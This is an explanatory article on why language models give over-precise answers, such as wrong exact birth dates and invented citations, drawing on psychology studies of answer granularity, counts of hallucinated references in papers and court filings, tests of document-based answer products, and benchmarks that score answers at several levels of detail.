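# Why language models prefer confident specific details over vague hedged ones

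## What counts as too much detail, and how models are trained

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer factual questions more precisely than what they have learned can support. They give an exact date when only the year is reliable, or a city when only the country is. In December 2023, Yona, Aharoni and Geva repeatedly asked ChatGPT 3.5 when the economist Mark Bils was born (*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, 2024). The answers included "March 22, 1958", "May 19, 1958" and "August 15, 1958". Bils was born on December 1, 1958, so all three had the right year but the wrong month and day.

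A language model writes by drawing each next piece of text from a set of probabilities, so the same question can produce a different answer each time. The parts that stay the same across answers are a rough sign of what the model has learned. For Bils, the year stayed the same while the day and month kept changing. The model gave a full date even though "1958" alone would have been true.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report a harsher case in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply with a day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The answers had nothing in common, so the model had no reliable rougher answer to give, and the prompt's format didn't allow one anyway. The model should have declined to answer, whereas declining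 in the Bils example would have withheld a usable year.

Specificity means how far an answer narrows the possibilities, so a day is more specific than a year and a city is more specific than a country. A coarser answer is a true but less specific answer to the same question. An answer has too much detail when it is more specific than what the model has reliably learned, which is a different fault from being wrong. A full date that is right by luck is still too specific. If the model gives the same false date every time it is sampled, the error is of another kind, because the model has learned something false. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) makes the same distinction, estimating confidence from the agreement between sampled answers and checking correctness against outside references.

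### Hedging, abstaining and answering more coarsely

Suppose a model's sampled answers agree that Albert Einstein was born in 1879 but give different dates within that year, and its next answer would be "March 10, 1879". (The true date is March 14.) There are three ways to tell the reader that part of the answer is uncertain.

A hedge such as "probably March 10, 1879" expresses doubt without changing the claim. Ellinger and Groh point out that this wording doesn't show whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt. A reader who only needs the year may distrust it even when it is correct, and a reader filling in a form may copy down the wrong day.

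Abstention means declining to answer, as in "I don't know". It asserts nothing false, but the reader loses the year as well.

The coarser answer, "1879", keeps the reliable part, and the missing day and month suggest where the model's information stops. But people also say "1879" when they know the full date and think the year is enough, and the bare year doesn't show how confident the speaker is in it. A speaker can also combine a range with a hedge. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, imagine someone who has to say how many players a hockey team has. The person could reply "I'm pretty sure it is between 4 and 12", or say "between 4 and 7" and warn that they are not so sure.

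Researchers disagree about which of these is honest enough. "Hallucination" usually means a plausible but false statement that a language model produces. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, would reserve the word for errors delivered without appropriate qualification. By that definition, "probably March 10, 1879" is not a hallucination if the hedge reflects real uncertainty inside the model, even though the reader still gets the wrong day. Ellinger and Groh treat coarsening and hedging as complements, since coarsening changes what an answer claims and hedging conveys confidence in the claim that remains.

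Most of the research measures how often models hedge or abstain, rather than how specific their answers are. A model could learn to say "I don't know" far more often and still give a full date whenever it answers.

### Why extra detail can only lower the chance of being right

Every situation in which "March 22, 1958" is true is also a situation in which "1958" is true. The reverse does not hold. So the full date can never be more probable than the year it contains:

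P(full date) = P(year) × P(month, given the year) × P(day, given the month and year)

Each factor is at most 1, so each added detail either leaves the product unchanged or shrinks it. Say a model gives 1958 a probability of 80%. If that year is right, the model's most likely month has a 25% chance, and if the month is also right, its most likely day has a 20% chance. Then "1958" is right four times in five, "March 1958" one time in five (0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20), and "March 22, 1958" one time in twenty-five (0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04). A model that had learned nothing beyond the year would get the full date right only about one time in 456 (0.80 ÷ 365). The product stays high only when the speaker knows the details. For a parent giving a child's birthday, every factor is close to 1.

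Ellinger and Groh took the birth and death dates that Ministral 3 3B, a small model, had given for well-known people and kept only the year. The share of correct answers rose from 38% to 75%.

A specific answer can feel more believable than a vague one even when it is less likely to be true. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people rank a specific claim as more probable than a broader one that contains it. A post on the philosophy blog Imperfect Cognitions (2022) explains this sympathetically, saying that people want a guess to be informative and will accept a lower chance of being right in exchange. For example, "Yale" is a good guess and "Yale, Stanford, or NYU" is a weird one, although the longer answer is true whenever the shorter one is.

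The 80% and the 4% in the example are worth acting on only if they match how often such answers are right. This match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration. When a calibrated model gives answers 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right. The definition doesn't cover which answer the model should print, so a model could correctly give "March 22, 1958" a 4% probability and still print it.

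Good calibration does not guarantee that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues (2026) describe a case where every answer gets a confidence score of 60% and 60% of the answers are right. The scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which questions to answer with a full date.

### How people choose a level of detail

People constantly move between levels of detail, mostly without noticing. Hobbs (1995), in *Sketch of an Ontology Underlying the Way We Talk about the World*, uses the example of a road, which is a line to someone planning a trip, a surface to someone steering along it, and a volume to someone who has hit a pothole. Hobbs defines a granularity by which things a person treats as the same. If only the country matters, any two places in Italy count as the same. Every day likewise belongs to exactly one calendar year, so giving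 only the year is clearly a coarser version of giving the date. "Around 1958" has less clear boundaries because it overlaps with "around 1959", much like Hobbs's example of treating points within a centimetre of each other as the same. Ellinger and Groh built their training data mainly from dates and places partly because these nest neatly.

Yona and colleagues, in the 2024 paper with the Bils example, assume that people match the detail in their answers to what they know. Someone asked for a birthday gives the full date for their own son, perhaps a year or decade for a celebrity, and says "I don't know" for a stranger. Psychologists have tested roughly this assumption and found that people match detail to knowledge less well than it suggests.

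Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, proposed that people trade off accuracy against informativeness. One of their studies, which they describe again in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), asked people to compare two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300". The respondents knew that the true figure was 159, yet about 90% preferred the narrow estimate, even though only the broad one included that figure. There is some sense in this preference, because the narrow range misses by only nine countries, while the broad one is nearly useless for making any decision.

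People who produce estimates behave as if they expect such an audience. In the 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answer, and 43% of the ranges did. To reach 95%, the typical respondent would have needed ranges 17 times wider. Overconfidence may explain part of this gap, but Yaniv and Foster also suggest that timing contributes, because a listener can tell at once whether an answer is informative and usually finds out later, if ever, whether it was right.

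Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, proposed that people choose how much detail to give by picking the most precise answer that still feels sure enough. A witness asked when an accident happened might consider an answer to the nearest minute, then five minutes, then ten, and stop at the first that feels at least 90% certain. In their first experiment, 40 students answered 40 questions at two levels of detail, such as placing a tennis player's last Wimbledon title within three years and within ten. They then picked which answer they would give as expert witnesses before a government committee. The finer answers were right 32% of the time and the coarser ones 75%. The students chose the finer answer for 41% of the questions, and 59% of all the answers they chose were right.

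Those choices depended loosely on what the students knew. When they picked the finer answer, it was right half the time; when they picked the coarser one, the finer answer would have been right only 21% of the time. A second experiment, which collected confidence ratings, found a bias toward detail. Students averaged 45% confidence in their finer answers but got only 28% of them right, while they averaged 71% confidence in their coarser answers and got 65% right.

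Goldsmith and colleagues compared their rule with a more complex one, in which a person multiplies each answer's chance of being right by how informative it is and picks the highest product. The simpler rule predicted the students' choices better, but the complex one helps show how odd the Bils answers are. With the invented figures above, 80% for the year and 4% for the full date, a correct full date would have to be 20 times as informative as a correct year before stating it made sense.

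The simple rule fails where people know very little. Someone with no idea when Disney released *Snow White* could be sure enough only of a range like "between 1880 and 1970", which nobody says in conversation. Ackerman and Goldsmith therefore added a second requirement, a minimum of informativeness, and tested what happens when the two conflict. They let 24 students answer with ranges of any width, as if helping a friend. The students did not widen their ranges enough to make their answers to hard questions as accurate as those to easier ones. They were right on 37% of the hard questions and 63% of the easier ones. They were also less confident in their answers to the hard questions, so they knowingly gave answers they doubted rather than uselessly broad ones.

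When Ackerman and Goldsmith gave a new group of students a "don't know" button, the students used it for 45% of the hard questions and 30% of the easier ones. So some over-precise answers come from people who have no acceptable way to decline. Still, Goldsmith, Koriat and Pansky (2005) found in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting Over Time* that as memory faded over a week, people's accuracy fell more slowly when they could choose the level of detail.

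The human results show that over-precision is not unique to machines. They cannot establish that a language model gives a false birthday for the same reasons a person would, because the model's habits come from training rather than a wish to impress a friend.

### How a model is trained

Training happens in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, a model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to make the words that come next more probable. The resulting base model continues text plausibly. Pretraining rewards matching the text and does not separately check whether a statement is true.

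Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually combine several methods, and the question about Bils shows what each one works with:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example questions with written answers and learns to imitate them. If the example answer is a full date, the level of detail is part of what it imitates.
- In preference training, raters compare two answers, say "March 22, 1958" and "1958", and record which they like better. Developers often use these records, the preference data, to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly.
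- In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a reward model or from an automatic comparison with a reference answer. If the reference is "December 1, 1958", a great deal depends on what the scorer does with "1958".

Researchers have proposed four causes of excessive detail, and several could operate at once. First, Kalai and colleagues argue that a model pretrained on text full of patternless facts, such as birthdays, will generate false claims that look just like the true ones. Second, raters may favour answers that sound exact and sure, and reward models trained on their judgments may score such answers higher. Third, Kalai and colleagues blame tests that give no credit for "I don't know", because a guess like "September 30" might earn some. Fourth, Yona, Geva and Matias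 conjecture that models may lack the internal signals needed to separate their true answers from their errors.

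## Invented names, numbers and citations in everyday use

Researchers were looking for errors when they got the false birthdays from ChatGPT and DeepSeek-V3. People who use language models for ordinary work also get invented details. Invented citations are the best-documented kind because anyone can check whether a cited paper or court case exists.

### Why citations are hard to get right

A citation to a journal article is very specific, since it needs the right authors, title, journal, year and pages. The chances of getting each part right multiply, as they do for a full date. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each of these five parts right, given that the earlier parts are right, the whole citation is right 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At 70% for each part, it is right only 17% of the time.

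The format of a citation is much easier to learn than the facts in it. Reference lists follow a few fixed patterns, so a model trained on many of them can supply surnames, a year and a believable page range for a paper that doesn't exist. A reference list also has no place for a vaguer answer, such as "psychologists studied this in the 1990s", that a writer could give in an ordinary sentence.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing-education papers, describes a false entry that has the title and venue of a real paper but lists entirely wrong authors. The names belong to prominent scholars in the field who published nothing together that year. This looks like the Bils answers, where the year was right and the model filled in the rest. When the title is invented too, it is much harder to tell whether the model had learned that research on the topic existed or had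 learned nothing relevant.

### Scientific papers

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the largest count so far, covering 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in two large academic indexes. They then used a language model to help remove items that weren't academic references and clean up garbled titles, and searched for the remaining titles on Google Scholar.

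Some references still matched nothing, but formatting errors and obscure sources had caused that before chatbots existed too. The unmatched share stayed roughly level until late 2022 and rose sharply in 2023, so Zhao and colleagues counted only the excess over the old level as hallucinated. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, which hosts preprints (papers posted before journal review) mainly in physics, mathematics and computing. It was 0.21% on bioRxiv, which hosts biology preprints, and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. It was 0.27% in a 10% sample of PubMed Central, an archive of published journal articles. If the trend held to the end of the year, these four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

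This method gives a rate but doesn't identify which references are false, and it assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their earlier level. There is some evidence that language models caused the rise. On arXiv, subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing have more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same holds for individual papers. But the data can't show why a model invented a reference, because weak knowledge, a failed web search and a prompt requiring ten sources would all result in the same unmatched reference.

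The estimate is probably too low, because Zhao and colleagues checked only whether titles exist. The computing-education reference with a real title and false authors would have passed their check.

Most of the affected papers contain only a few bad references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors accept a mix of real and invented references without checking them all. When the names on an invented reference matched real researchers, those researchers had published 69% more than those named on comparable real references. A model would produce this pattern if it filled in names that appear often in the field when it didn't know the author.

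Other researchers have looked for individual false references at conferences, where they can say exactly which papers are affected:

- GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Its software flagged references that it could not find through web searches, academic databases or document identifiers, and its staff then checked them by hand. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), they confirmed 100 invented references in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned.
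- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every 2024 and 2025 paper from three major conferences on language technology, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. Nearly 300 papers had at least one invented reference. Half of these came from the latest conference, EMNLP 2025.
- In *Testing Our Foundations*, manual checks of 464 suspicious references confirmed 30 as invented, spread over 14 papers. At SIGCSE TS, a conference on teaching computer science, the number rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

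The last study confirmed only about one in fifteen suspicious references as invented. Its standard was deliberately strict, so some of the others may also be invented. Counting every flagged reference would overstate the total, since it would include typing errors and real sources missing from the databases.

All these studies count the invented references that remained after authors had a chance to check them, so they are weak evidence of how often models invent references. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which between 20% and 91% of the references that models generated were invented, depending on the model and the date. The published rates are far lower, partly because many references never came from a model and partly because authors removed some of the false ones. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of invented references get past arXiv's moderators. They also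 followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85% of the invented references remained.

### Court filings and news answers

A legal citation requires as much specific detail as an academic one, including the parties, the court, the year and where the decision appears. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that a public list of US court cases with citations invented by AI had grown to 1,598 entries by June 2026, from about 200 one year before. In one, lawyers cited 15 nonexistent cases and submitted eight fabricated quotations, and the court imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions.

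The count is rough. Voss's article is a secondary source, and its headline figure for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model conflicts with the testing firm's own page, which gives 11%. The count also can't be turned into a rate, because a filing normally reaches such a list only after a judge or an opposing lawyer has looked up a case and failed to find it, and nobody knows what share of filings get checked. The eightfold rise could come from more invented cases or from more people looking for them.

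Evidence on false details in chatbots' answers to the public is thinner. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, tested how AI assistants handle news in several languages and regions. The assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of the cases it evaluated, according to Voronoi, a site for data graphics. The total number of answers is known here because the testers chose which ones to evaluate. But misrepresentation covers more than invented figures and quotations, so the 45% can't be read as the share of answers that contain them.

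### Products that answer from documents

One common remedy is to give the model documents to work from. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three RAG products, from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai, in August 2026. They asked 1,000 short factual questions three times each, and also put them to an OpenAI model that had no documents.

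They had collected one web page for each question and given all three products the same pages. For 18 of the questions, the page turned out not to contain the answer. They kept these questions to test whether a product would indicate that its documents didn't help.

A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 points and declining scored 0. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if the system is at least 80% sure, since four right answers offset one wrong one. Do Rosario and colleagues did not tell the providers about the rule, so the scores reflect the products' usual behaviour rather than an attempt to maximise points. Any answer to one of the 18 questions also lost 4 points, even if it was true, because the documents could not have supplied it.

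| System | Right, out of all questions | Declined | Right when it answered | Answered although the documents lacked the answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 12 of 54 | +0.86 |
| Google Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 53 of 54 | +0.79 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 9 of 54 | +0.77 |
| OpenAI model without documents | 28.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% | does not apply | −1.93 |

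The documents made the biggest difference. Without them, the OpenAI model got more than half of all questions wrong, compared with 2–3% for the three products. The products were almost equally accurate when they answered, and differed mainly in how often they declined to answer.

Google's product answered the missing-answer questions in 53 of 54 trials. Of those answers, 33 were correct and 20 were false. The questions concern public facts, so the underlying model had presumably learned the correct answers in training. The same habit is likely to produce invented answers when the documents are private contracts or medical records, according to do Rosario and colleagues, but they did not test this.

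CustomGPT.ai's product declined most often of the three but had the lowest score, because it also declined many questions that its documents could answer. In 258 of those 289 refusals, its search had returned no sources. When the search returned something, the product usually answered, and 98% of its wrong answers to such questions cited a source. So the model typically erred when it had some material that did not settle the question. This resembles the Bils case, but the graders marked answers only as right or wrong, so nobody knows whether a less specific answer would have been true.

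The ranking warrants caution, partly because all three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product was among those ranked. On the missing-answer questions, that product and OpenAI's differed by only one question out of 18, although the gap between those two and Google's is much too large to be chance. Google's product ran on a lighter model, Gemini 3 Flash, with minimal reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about Google's strongest models. The Google and OpenAI products also received an explicit instruction on how to decline, which CustomGPT.ai's platform could not accept. Google's product almost never declined despite that instruction.

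### Whether newer models know more or decline more

A model can make fewer errors by learning more facts or by answering fewer questions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, helps to distinguish the two because it counts wrong answers separately from refusals. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

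The test has two main measures of error. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. Suppose a model gets 60% of the questions right and 30% wrong, and declines the other 10%. Its net score is 30. Its hallucination rate is 75%, because it gave wrong answers to 30 of every 40 questions it didn't get right. A high hallucination rate therefore doesn't mean that most of a model's answers are false.

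In late 2025, only four of 40 models had a positive net score, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The leading models have since improved a great deal, in different ways. In the table below, the shares of wrong answers are calculated from Artificial Analysis's published scores, as is the share of right answers for Gemini 4 Carbon. "Neither" combines refusals with partial answers.

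| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | original | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | original | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5 | original | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | original | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Google's models make fewer errors mainly because they decline to answer more often. In Artificial Analysis's figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered no more questions correctly than Gemini 3 Pro, but it gave just over half as many wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the current ranking with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 gets more questions right than Carbon but gives more than four times as many wrong answers.

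OpenAI's improvement is similar. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a 4-point gain in accuracy. In Artificial Analysis' ranking for the original test, Claude models took the top three places for accuracy and the third scored 65%, so Astra got at most 65% of the questions right. Of the remaining questions, at least 35% of the total, Astra declined a larger share than Sol's rate would imply, which reduced wrong answers by at least 14 percentage points, while the gain in accuracy can explain a reduction of only about 4 points.

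Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered ten percentage points more questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro, with about the same share of wrong answers, so its advantage was knowledge. Its successor, Fable 5.1, was slightly more accurate but also guessed more. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% for Fable 5 to 72.6% for Fable 5.1, which cancelled out the gain in accuracy. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so these figures describe earlier versions.

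A low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence that a model is useful. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the original test, 1%. Companies also use the term for different measures. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). Neither number is comparable with the 51% from Artificial Analysis.

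The hallucination rate also treats partial answers like refusals. If a grader counted "1958" as a partial answer to a question about a full date, a model that learned to give the year would get the same rate as one that learned to say "I don't know". Partial answers seem to be rare, at least for Fable 5.1. It attempted 93.4% of the questions, and its right and wrong answers add up to about 91%, which leaves only about 2% for partial answers.

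## Tests that compare the detail in an answer with what the model knows

Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate treats a partial answer like a refusal, and most right-or-wrong tests treat it like an error. A model that gives the wrong day in the right year gets the same mark as one that is off by a century. Several groups of researchers have therefore built tests that accept answers at more than one level of detail. They can use these tests to compare how precisely a model answers with how precisely it could have answered correctly.

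### Questions with several correct answers

In 2024 Yona and colleagues published GRANOLA-EQ, a test that pairs each question with a list of correct answers, ordered from most to least specific. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" the answers are "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" and "England". For the author of *The Adding Machine* they are "Elmer Rice", "an American playwright" and "a playwright". The test has 12,452 questions of 16 kinds, with an average of 2.9 answers each. None of them asks for a date, so the Bils birthday, the paper's opening example, is not in the test.

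The questions and their most specific answers came from an older dataset. To get the less specific answers, Yona and colleagues gave a language model short descriptions of the people and places in the questions and told it to stop before reaching answers anyone could guess from the question alone. They checked 124 questions by hand. All the generated answers were true, but 6% of the examples had an uninformative answer such as "a music label" and 9% had answers in the wrong order.

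The test has two scores. A program compares the model's answer with the list and finds the finest entry that it matches, at position i. Accuracy is 1 if the answer matches any entry and 0 otherwise. Informativeness gives less credit further down the list:

informativeness = e^(−λ(i − 1)), or 0 if nothing matches

The number λ controls how fast the credit falls. If λ is 0.5, say, Westcliff-on-Sea earns 1, Essex 0.61 and England 0.37.

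Yona and colleagues tested two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model. With standard decoding, in which the model writes the most probable next piece of text at each step, the larger one matched the most specific answer on 49.5% of the questions. It matched only a less specific answer on another 5.6% and matched none on 44.9%. Accepting less specific answers raised its accuracy by less than six points because it seldom gave them.

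That gain may be small because the model learned the county or country but still named a town, or because it learned nothing about these people. Yona and colleagues have evidence for the first explanation. When they used a method called DRAG, which merges several sampled answers into one coarser answer, accepting coarser answers raised accuracy by nearly 20 points. They acknowledge that some of this larger gain may be guesswork, since a model can guess that someone with a Russian-sounding name was born in Russia without having learned anything about the person.

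A model may also give a vaguer answer than it could. In *InFact*, Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) argue that a model asked where Barack Obama was born may answer "the United States" even though it has learned the name of the hospital, because its training text mentions Obama together with the country more often. This probably happens, but it can't be common on GRANOLA-EQ. Any true but needlessly vague answers would have to be among the 5.6%, and the larger PaLM 2 model gave eight times as many answers that matched nothing.

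### Cutting answers down to one level

Ellinger and Groh tested more recent models in 2026 and included questions about dates. Their dataset, Vital Persons, covers 1,640 people from Wikipedia's list of its most important biographies. It gives their birth and death dates and, for most, the places, all taken from the database Wikidata. The researchers reserved a tenth of the people for testing, which gave about 320 questions on dates and 250 on places. These people are famous, so their names almost certainly appeared in a model's training data, but it is unclear how much detail the model retained.

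The four models were LFM2.5-1.2B, Ministral 3 3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 31B, where the last number is the model's size in billions of parameters. All four were already post-trained assistants, but Ellinger and Groh call them "base" models because they had not yet fine-tuned them.

The scoring accepted coarser answers, so a model could get full marks for accuracy by giving only the year. Ellinger and Groh applied a "best fixed cap" to find out how much correct information the answers contained. A program cut more detailed answers down to a fixed level of detail, for example from "March 10, 1879" to "1879", and left the rest unchanged. For each model, they chose one level for dates and one for places.

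| Model | Dates right | Dates right after the cut | Places right | Places right after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM | 13.84% | 87.11% (century) | 31.10% | 58.66% (country) |
| Ministral | 38.36% | 74.53% (year) | 44.09% | 63.78% (country) |
| Qwen | 61.01% | 83.96% (year) | 40.16% | 61.02% (country) |
| Gemma | 50.00% | 83.33% (year) | 59.45% | 59.45% (city) |

Cutting each date to its year produced correct answers to 59% of the date questions that Ministral and Qwen had originally got wrong or left unanswered, and to 67% for Gemma. The cut adds no information, so the correct year must already have been in those answers. Most of these models' failures on dates were therefore failures on the day or month.

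A few of those rescued answers may have been correct to begin with. Wikidata records only a year for some historical figures, and the scoring then marks a full date as wrong even if it is true, because the reference has no day to compare it with. Ellinger and Groh expect this to be rare, but they did not check how complete the references are.

They also chose the level of each cut after seeing the test results, which makes the cut look better than if they had fixed the level in advance. This matters if the cut is meant as a remedy, but it matters less for measuring excess detail, because the year in Ministral's answers was right 75% of the time regardless of why they chose to check the year.

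LFM's 87% is weak evidence of knowledge, because placing a famous person in the right century takes very little knowledge and a correct century counts as much toward accuracy as a correct day. Gemma's result on places is more informative. No cut in detail improved its score there, so Gemma gave about the right amount of detail about places, at least on average, although it gave too much about dates.

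But no single level of detail suits every question. Ministral correctly gave Judy Garland's full date of birth, June 10, 1922, in 19 of 20 sampled answers. Cutting that answer to the year would drop the month and day, which the model had learned. Asked when the film director David Lean died, Gemma answered April 20, 1991. The true date is April 16, but all 20 of its samples gave April 1991, so the best answer would have been April 1991.

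Ellinger and Groh used this kind of agreement to estimate how much each model had learned about each question. They drew 20 answers and looked for the most specific value that at least 16 of them shared. In the data they kept for training, Ministral's answers had such a value for 1,815 date questions, and for 70% of those the value was less specific than a full date. The share was 95% for LFM, 44% for Qwen and 41% for Gemma.

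Agreement measures consistency, though, and a model can be consistently wrong. All 20 of Gemma's samples said the chemist Harold Urey was born in 1898, but he was born in 1893. A coarser answer would have helped only if it gave just the decade or century, and the model had no visible reason to prefer "the 1890s".

### What a correct answer is worth

Accuracy alone would reward a model for answering every question with a century. Ellinger and Groh therefore also calculated a utility, which gives a correct answer more credit the further it narrows the possibilities:

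value of a correct answer = log(starting range ÷ remaining range) ÷ log(starting range ÷ finest range)

For dates, the starting range is 1,000 years and the finest is one day, or 1/365 of a year. The bottom of the fraction is then the logarithm of 365,000, which is 5.56 in base 10. A correct year narrows 1,000 years to one, and the logarithm of 1,000 is 3, so a year is worth 3 ÷ 5.56, or about 0.54. The other levels follow in the same way:

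| Correct answer | Remaining range | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 1/365 of a year | 1 |
| Month | 1/12 of a year | 0.73 |
| Year | 1 year | 0.54 |
| Decade | 10 years | 0.36 |
| Century | 100 years | 0.18 |

Each tenfold narrowing adds the same 0.18 to the score. This improves on GRANOLA-EQ's informativeness score, which falls by the same proportion at every step down the list, however large the step. For places, Ellinger and Groh counted how many of the 1,092 cities in their data each answer leaves possible. Naming a country typically leaves 32 cities possible and scores 0.51.

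A wrong answer scores −1 at any level of detail, and declining scores 0. In the invented example used earlier, the model has an 80% chance of getting the year right for Mark Bils and a 4% chance of getting the full date right. Answering "1958" scores 0.80 × 0.54 − 0.20 = 0.23 on average. Giving the full date scores 0.04 − 0.96 = −0.92, which is much worse than declining. Under this rule, a model should add the day and month only if it is at least 77% sure of them, assuming the year is right.

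Ministral's dates scored −0.24 on average, so the model would have done better by declining every question. Cutting its answers to the year raised the average to 0.15. Qwen's average rose from 0.20 to 0.29 and Gemma's from −0.03 to 0.30. LFM's rose from −0.74 to only 0.03, even though it got the century right 87% of the time.

Ellinger and Groh also published these averages with errors scored as 0 instead of −1, and comparing the two sets shows how rarely the models declined to answer or gave a less precise date. All four left fewer than 2% of the date questions unanswered. Ministral's correct dates scored 0.98 on average and Qwen's 0.97, so nearly all of them must have been full dates. These models hardly ever gave only a year, and Yona and colleagues had found the same pattern with towns and countries two years earlier.

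These results depend heavily on the size of the penalty for errors. With no penalty, cutting Qwen's dates to the year would lower its average from 0.59 to 0.45, because every correct full date would lose almost half its value. Gemma's average would fall slightly, and only Ministral's and LFM's could still rise. Whether Qwen gave too many full dates therefore depends on how much harm a wrong date does. A wrong date harms a quiz player and a probate lawyer differently, so no single penalty suits both.

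### Letting the model choose a range

Questions with numerical answers allow a more flexible test, because a model can answer with a range of any width. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to estimate quantities such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The reference answers are powers of ten (10¹³ for the pennies). The models had to give a range for the answer at a set confidence level, such as 99%.

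On average, the 99% ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time. The models also barely responded to the level of certainty requested. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when the target was 90% and 64% when it was 99%. Yaniv and Foster's respondents made the same error and were even further off.

For GPT-4o mini, Epstein and colleagues could also see the probabilities the model gave to different answers. They built ranges from these by adding the most probable answers until the total reached the target. At the 99% target, these ranges contained the true answer 90% of the time, so the model's probabilities supported a much wider range than the one it wrote. These were small models even in 2025, and estimating pennies is a different task from recalling a birthday, but ignorance alone doesn't easily explain the result.

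### Measuring detail without a fixed list

Most answers don't fall into nested levels of detail the way dates and places do, so it isn't obvious whether "a jazz musician from Ohio" is more specific than "a Grammy-winning trumpeter". *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure that scores the granularity of any English text without needing a list of correct answers.

Granuscore rates how detailed a phrase is on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower scores mean finer detail. It uses a model that represents words and phrases as points in a space, with general concepts near the centre and specific ones further out. The model learned this arrangement from WordNet, a database that sorts English words from general to specific. Granuscore measures a phrase's distance from the centre and compares the phrase with 999 fixed reference points, then uses a second model, trained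 on GRANOLA-EQ, to turn the results into a score. A sentence's score is the average of its phrases' scores. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, "Tony Hawk was born in the United States" scores 55, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 82.

Granuscore put two answers in the right order 89% of the time when they came from the same GRANOLA-EQ list, and 84% of the time when they answered unrelated questions. Counting words did no better than chance.

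Ellinger and colleagues then applied the measure to five openly available models, one of them in two modes, on 16,689 questions from four existing tests. Wrong answers scored 66.0 on average and correct ones 69.6, so the wrong answers were slightly more detailed. This is weak evidence of excess detail, because the reference answers to the questions that models got wrong were also much more detailed, at 45.8 against 59.4. Questions that ask for fine details are harder, which could produce the pattern even if no model ever added a detail it should have left out.

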